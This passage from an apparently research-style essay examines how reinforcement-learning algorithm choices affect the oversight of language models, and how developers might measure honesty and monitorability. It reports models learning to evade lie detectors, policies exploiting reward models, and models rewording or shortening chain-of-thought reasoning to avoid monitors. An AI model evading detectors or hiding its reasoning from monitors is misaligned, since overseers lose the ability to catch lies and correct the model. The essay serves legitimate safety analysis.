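OAPL is off-policy, but a developer who chose it because of Cundy and Gleave's advice might get no protection. Each new batch of answers comes from a fairly recent copy of the model and receives fresh rewards, so the model still explores. If the GRPO models learned to evade the lie detector through exploration, a model trained with OAPL could too. OAPL's KL term is also computed against the latest copy used to generate answers rather than the original model, so it wouldn't hold the model near an honest starting point. However, the long gap between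 copies would give an overseer more time to inspect a batch before the model finishes learning from it.

### Changing something other than the algorithm

One objection to choosing an algorithm for safety is that developers can often add the missing tool to the algorithm they already use. Virtual Sarsa changes a single term in ordinary Sarsa so that overrides don't affect what the agent learns. Developers can also add a critic to GRPO, or a reward model and fresh samples to DPO. The best reply is that the new component brings its own weaknesses. Online DPO in *CroCo* had a reward model that could be corrected, but the policy learned to exploit it during training. Some additions also change the algorithm so much that the developer has in effect chosen a different one.

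Another objection is that the reward, the data and the environment matter more than the algorithm. Online DPO and GRPO have very different losses but scored within a point of each other on mathematics, while the source of the answers made a clear difference. Moving the coin in 2% of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent without any change of optimiser. But in the override experiments, changing only the algorithm produced opposite behaviour. The choices also depend on each other, because an offline method can't use fresh data and DPO can't apply a numerical penalty, even a well-designed one.

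The last objection is that a developer who accepts a weaker model may lose customers to a less cautious developer, whose model would then be the one in wide use. This objection is strongest where the performance gap is large, as in the chat results above, and weaker where the alternative is cheaper to train, as Zhang's method and OAPL are. A developer could also use an offline method only for the stage of training that uses a detector, but a later online stage might undo the benefit. Regulators or agreements between laboratories could reduce the competitive pressure. They would do better to set standards for measured behaviour than to prescribe an optimiser, since new algorithms appear every few months.

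### If future systems plan with value functions

Developers would face a different choice if the most capable systems stopped relying on policy gradients. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, expects human-like general intelligence to come from model-based reinforcement learning with an explicit value function, which is how he thinks the brain works. Such an agent would use a learned model of the world to consider possible plans and a learned critic to judge them.

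Current practice, however, favors policy gradients, which are model-free. In *Lecture 3* of a course on language-model training, Lambert calls reinforcement learning the "load-bearing step" for the most capable models, by which he means reinforcement learning with policy gradients. In forum debates, some writers conclude that the earlier expectation of model-based AI, which AlphaGo's success had encouraged, was wrong for language models. Others think that model-free training is only a first stage and that any system able to plan well will develop or acquire a world model. They cite Dreamer, a family of agents that learn inside their own world models. Policy gradients have worked much better for language models than many of these writers expected, but that doesn't show which design will work best for later systems.

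If Byrnes is right, overseers could inspect the agent's value function and possibly its plans. But the agent would also search for high-value outcomes while running, including outcomes that seem valuable only because of an error in its model or values. The same forum writers disagree about what such an agent pursues. Some argue that search corrects the value function's mistakes, so a system like AlphaZero, which combines a value network with search, does aim for the reward. Others reply that search in practice stops early and relies on the network, which may have learned to value something that merely accompanied winning.

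The corridor from the first section shows how search affects an audit. Suppose an overseer lowers the estimated value of S3 from 1 to 0 to keep the agent away from it. From S2, an agent that looks one move ahead now prefers to go up, which is worth 0.73. An agent that looks two moves ahead finds that moving down twice reaches the goal and is worth 0.9, whatever value S3 has. Value estimates therefore have less influence on an agent that searches further, so the overseer would also have to check the reward function and the world model.

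### What developers disclose

Developers of open models often describe their algorithms in detail. Ritter and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 discards sampled answers that have become unlikely under the current policy, and that Kimi K2 uses a squared-error loss similar to OAPL's. Developers' published reasons for such choices concern stability, speed and benchmark scores. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) justifies on-policy training by noting that older data can degrade learning. It uses a system that updates the model's weights while answers are still being generated, which keeps the data recent without leaving processors idle.

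Research on off-policy methods has had similar aims. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sorts the motives for using these methods into learning from demonstrations, coping with out-of-date samples and improving the theory, with no category for safety.

The companies behind the leading closed models disclose less. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card states that its reasoning models learn to reason "through reinforcement learning", and that they learn to try different strategies and recognise mistakes in the process. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic data. Outsiders can't tell from descriptions like these whether training used a critic, how strong the KL penalty was or how old the samples were. All three affect which interventions are possible, so outsiders can't check whether a company's choice helped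 or hurt oversight. No leading laboratory appears to have publicly given safety as its reason for preferring one of these optimisers to another.

Some trends conflict with the safety advice. Cundy and Gleave recommend a strong KL penalty, but many developers of reasoning models switch it off. Lambert explains that a verified reward leaves less to exploit, and that dropping the reference model saves memory. That reasoning is sound for the correctness of an answer, but it doesn't cover a model that reaches a correct answer in a way nobody wanted.

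### Limits on training against written reasoning

Safety has had a clearer effect on what laboratories allow the reward to depend on. Modern reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and answers alone. But a model penalised for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought may stop writing about it and still misbehave. Cundy and Gleave describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a model trained with such a penalty changed its reasoning to avoid triggering the monitor.

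Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* turns this into a strict rule that developers should train only on the final output and never on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because training on that signal would teach the model to evade detection. Cundy and Gleave's results are a partial exception, since training with a sufficiently accurate detector produced honest models. But developers can rely on that exception only if they know what share of the model's future lies the detector will catch, which they don't need to know to follow the strict rule.

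Laboratories have differed in how openly they say whether they train against the chain of thought. In late 2025, OpenAI said that it did not. Forum critics complained that Google DeepMind and xAI had said nothing on the subject, and that Anthropic had clarified its practice for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but not for Opus 4.5.

A developer who intends to follow the rule can still break it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such accident. Redwood Research argues that the mistake makes it harder to trust the model's reasoning to reveal an intention to misbehave.

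The learning algorithm also limits how well the rule can work. If a grader sees only the final answer and penalises it for admitting to a shortcut, basic GRPO also makes the reasoning that led to the admission less likely, because it penalises every token equally. Developers could exclude the reasoning tokens from the update, but then they would no longer train the reasoning directly, which is much of the purpose of the training.

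Excluding the reasoning from the reward doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative. OpenAI warns that changes in training procedure, data or scale could make it harder to monitor. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In one test, telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. OpenAI released the model with additional monitoring of its reasoning.

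### What a developer would have to measure

To justify an algorithm on safety grounds, a developer would have to show that it is safer at the same level of capability, because a model that has learned less may also misbehave less. Suppose a developer gets these results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Answers that are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, end of training | 60% | 10% |
| GRPO, end of training | 75% | 30% |
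| GRPO, halfway through | 60% | 8% |

A developer who is content to solve 60% of tasks could stop GRPO halfway and get a slightly more honest model than DPO produces, even though DPO looks three times as honest at the end of training. If the halfway GRPO model lied in 20% of its answers instead, DPO would be more honest at that level of capability, and the developer could ask whether the difference is worth giving up 15 points of capability. The comparison should also put the same effort into making each algorithm safe. Comparing a carefully tuned DPO run with a GRPO run that has its KL penalty switched off shows little about which algorithm is safer.

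The answer can depend on what the developer holds equal when comparing algorithms. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with choosing the best of many samples. When the two methods reached the same reward-model score, they also scored similarly on a second, more trusted reward model. But reinforcement learning had moved much further from the original model, so it would have looked worse at equal KL divergence, a measure of that distance. A developer who cares about results should compare the methods at equal capability, but one who has tested only the original model also has reason to care about the distance from it.

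To find out whether the algorithm is responsible, the developer would have to change one thing at a time, as Swamy and colleagues did. Comparing online with offline DPO would do this for lie detectors, but that comparison is still missing.

Besides scoring honesty, a developer would need to test how well people can still oversee the model. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test for written reasoning in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The tests check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning how a deliberate change to the task affected the model, which process the model used to reach its answer, and whether the answer has a particular property, such as exploiting a flaw in the task. If one algorithm produced slightly fewer lies but much less informative reasoning, the developer might reasonably prefer the other.

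The tests must also be unaffected by training, which is why Cundy and Gleave advise keeping one monitor out of the labelling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now specifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training, and warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

The developer would need several training runs of each algorithm and far more test questions than the 100 per model in the lie-detector comparison. Reliably distinguishing a 5% lying rate from a 10% rate would take about 430 answers from each model, even if every training run gave the same result. Rare failures are harder to compare, because a model that passes all 300 of 300 independent tests could still fail about 1% of the time. Those tests would not reveal a difference between two algorithms smaller than that.
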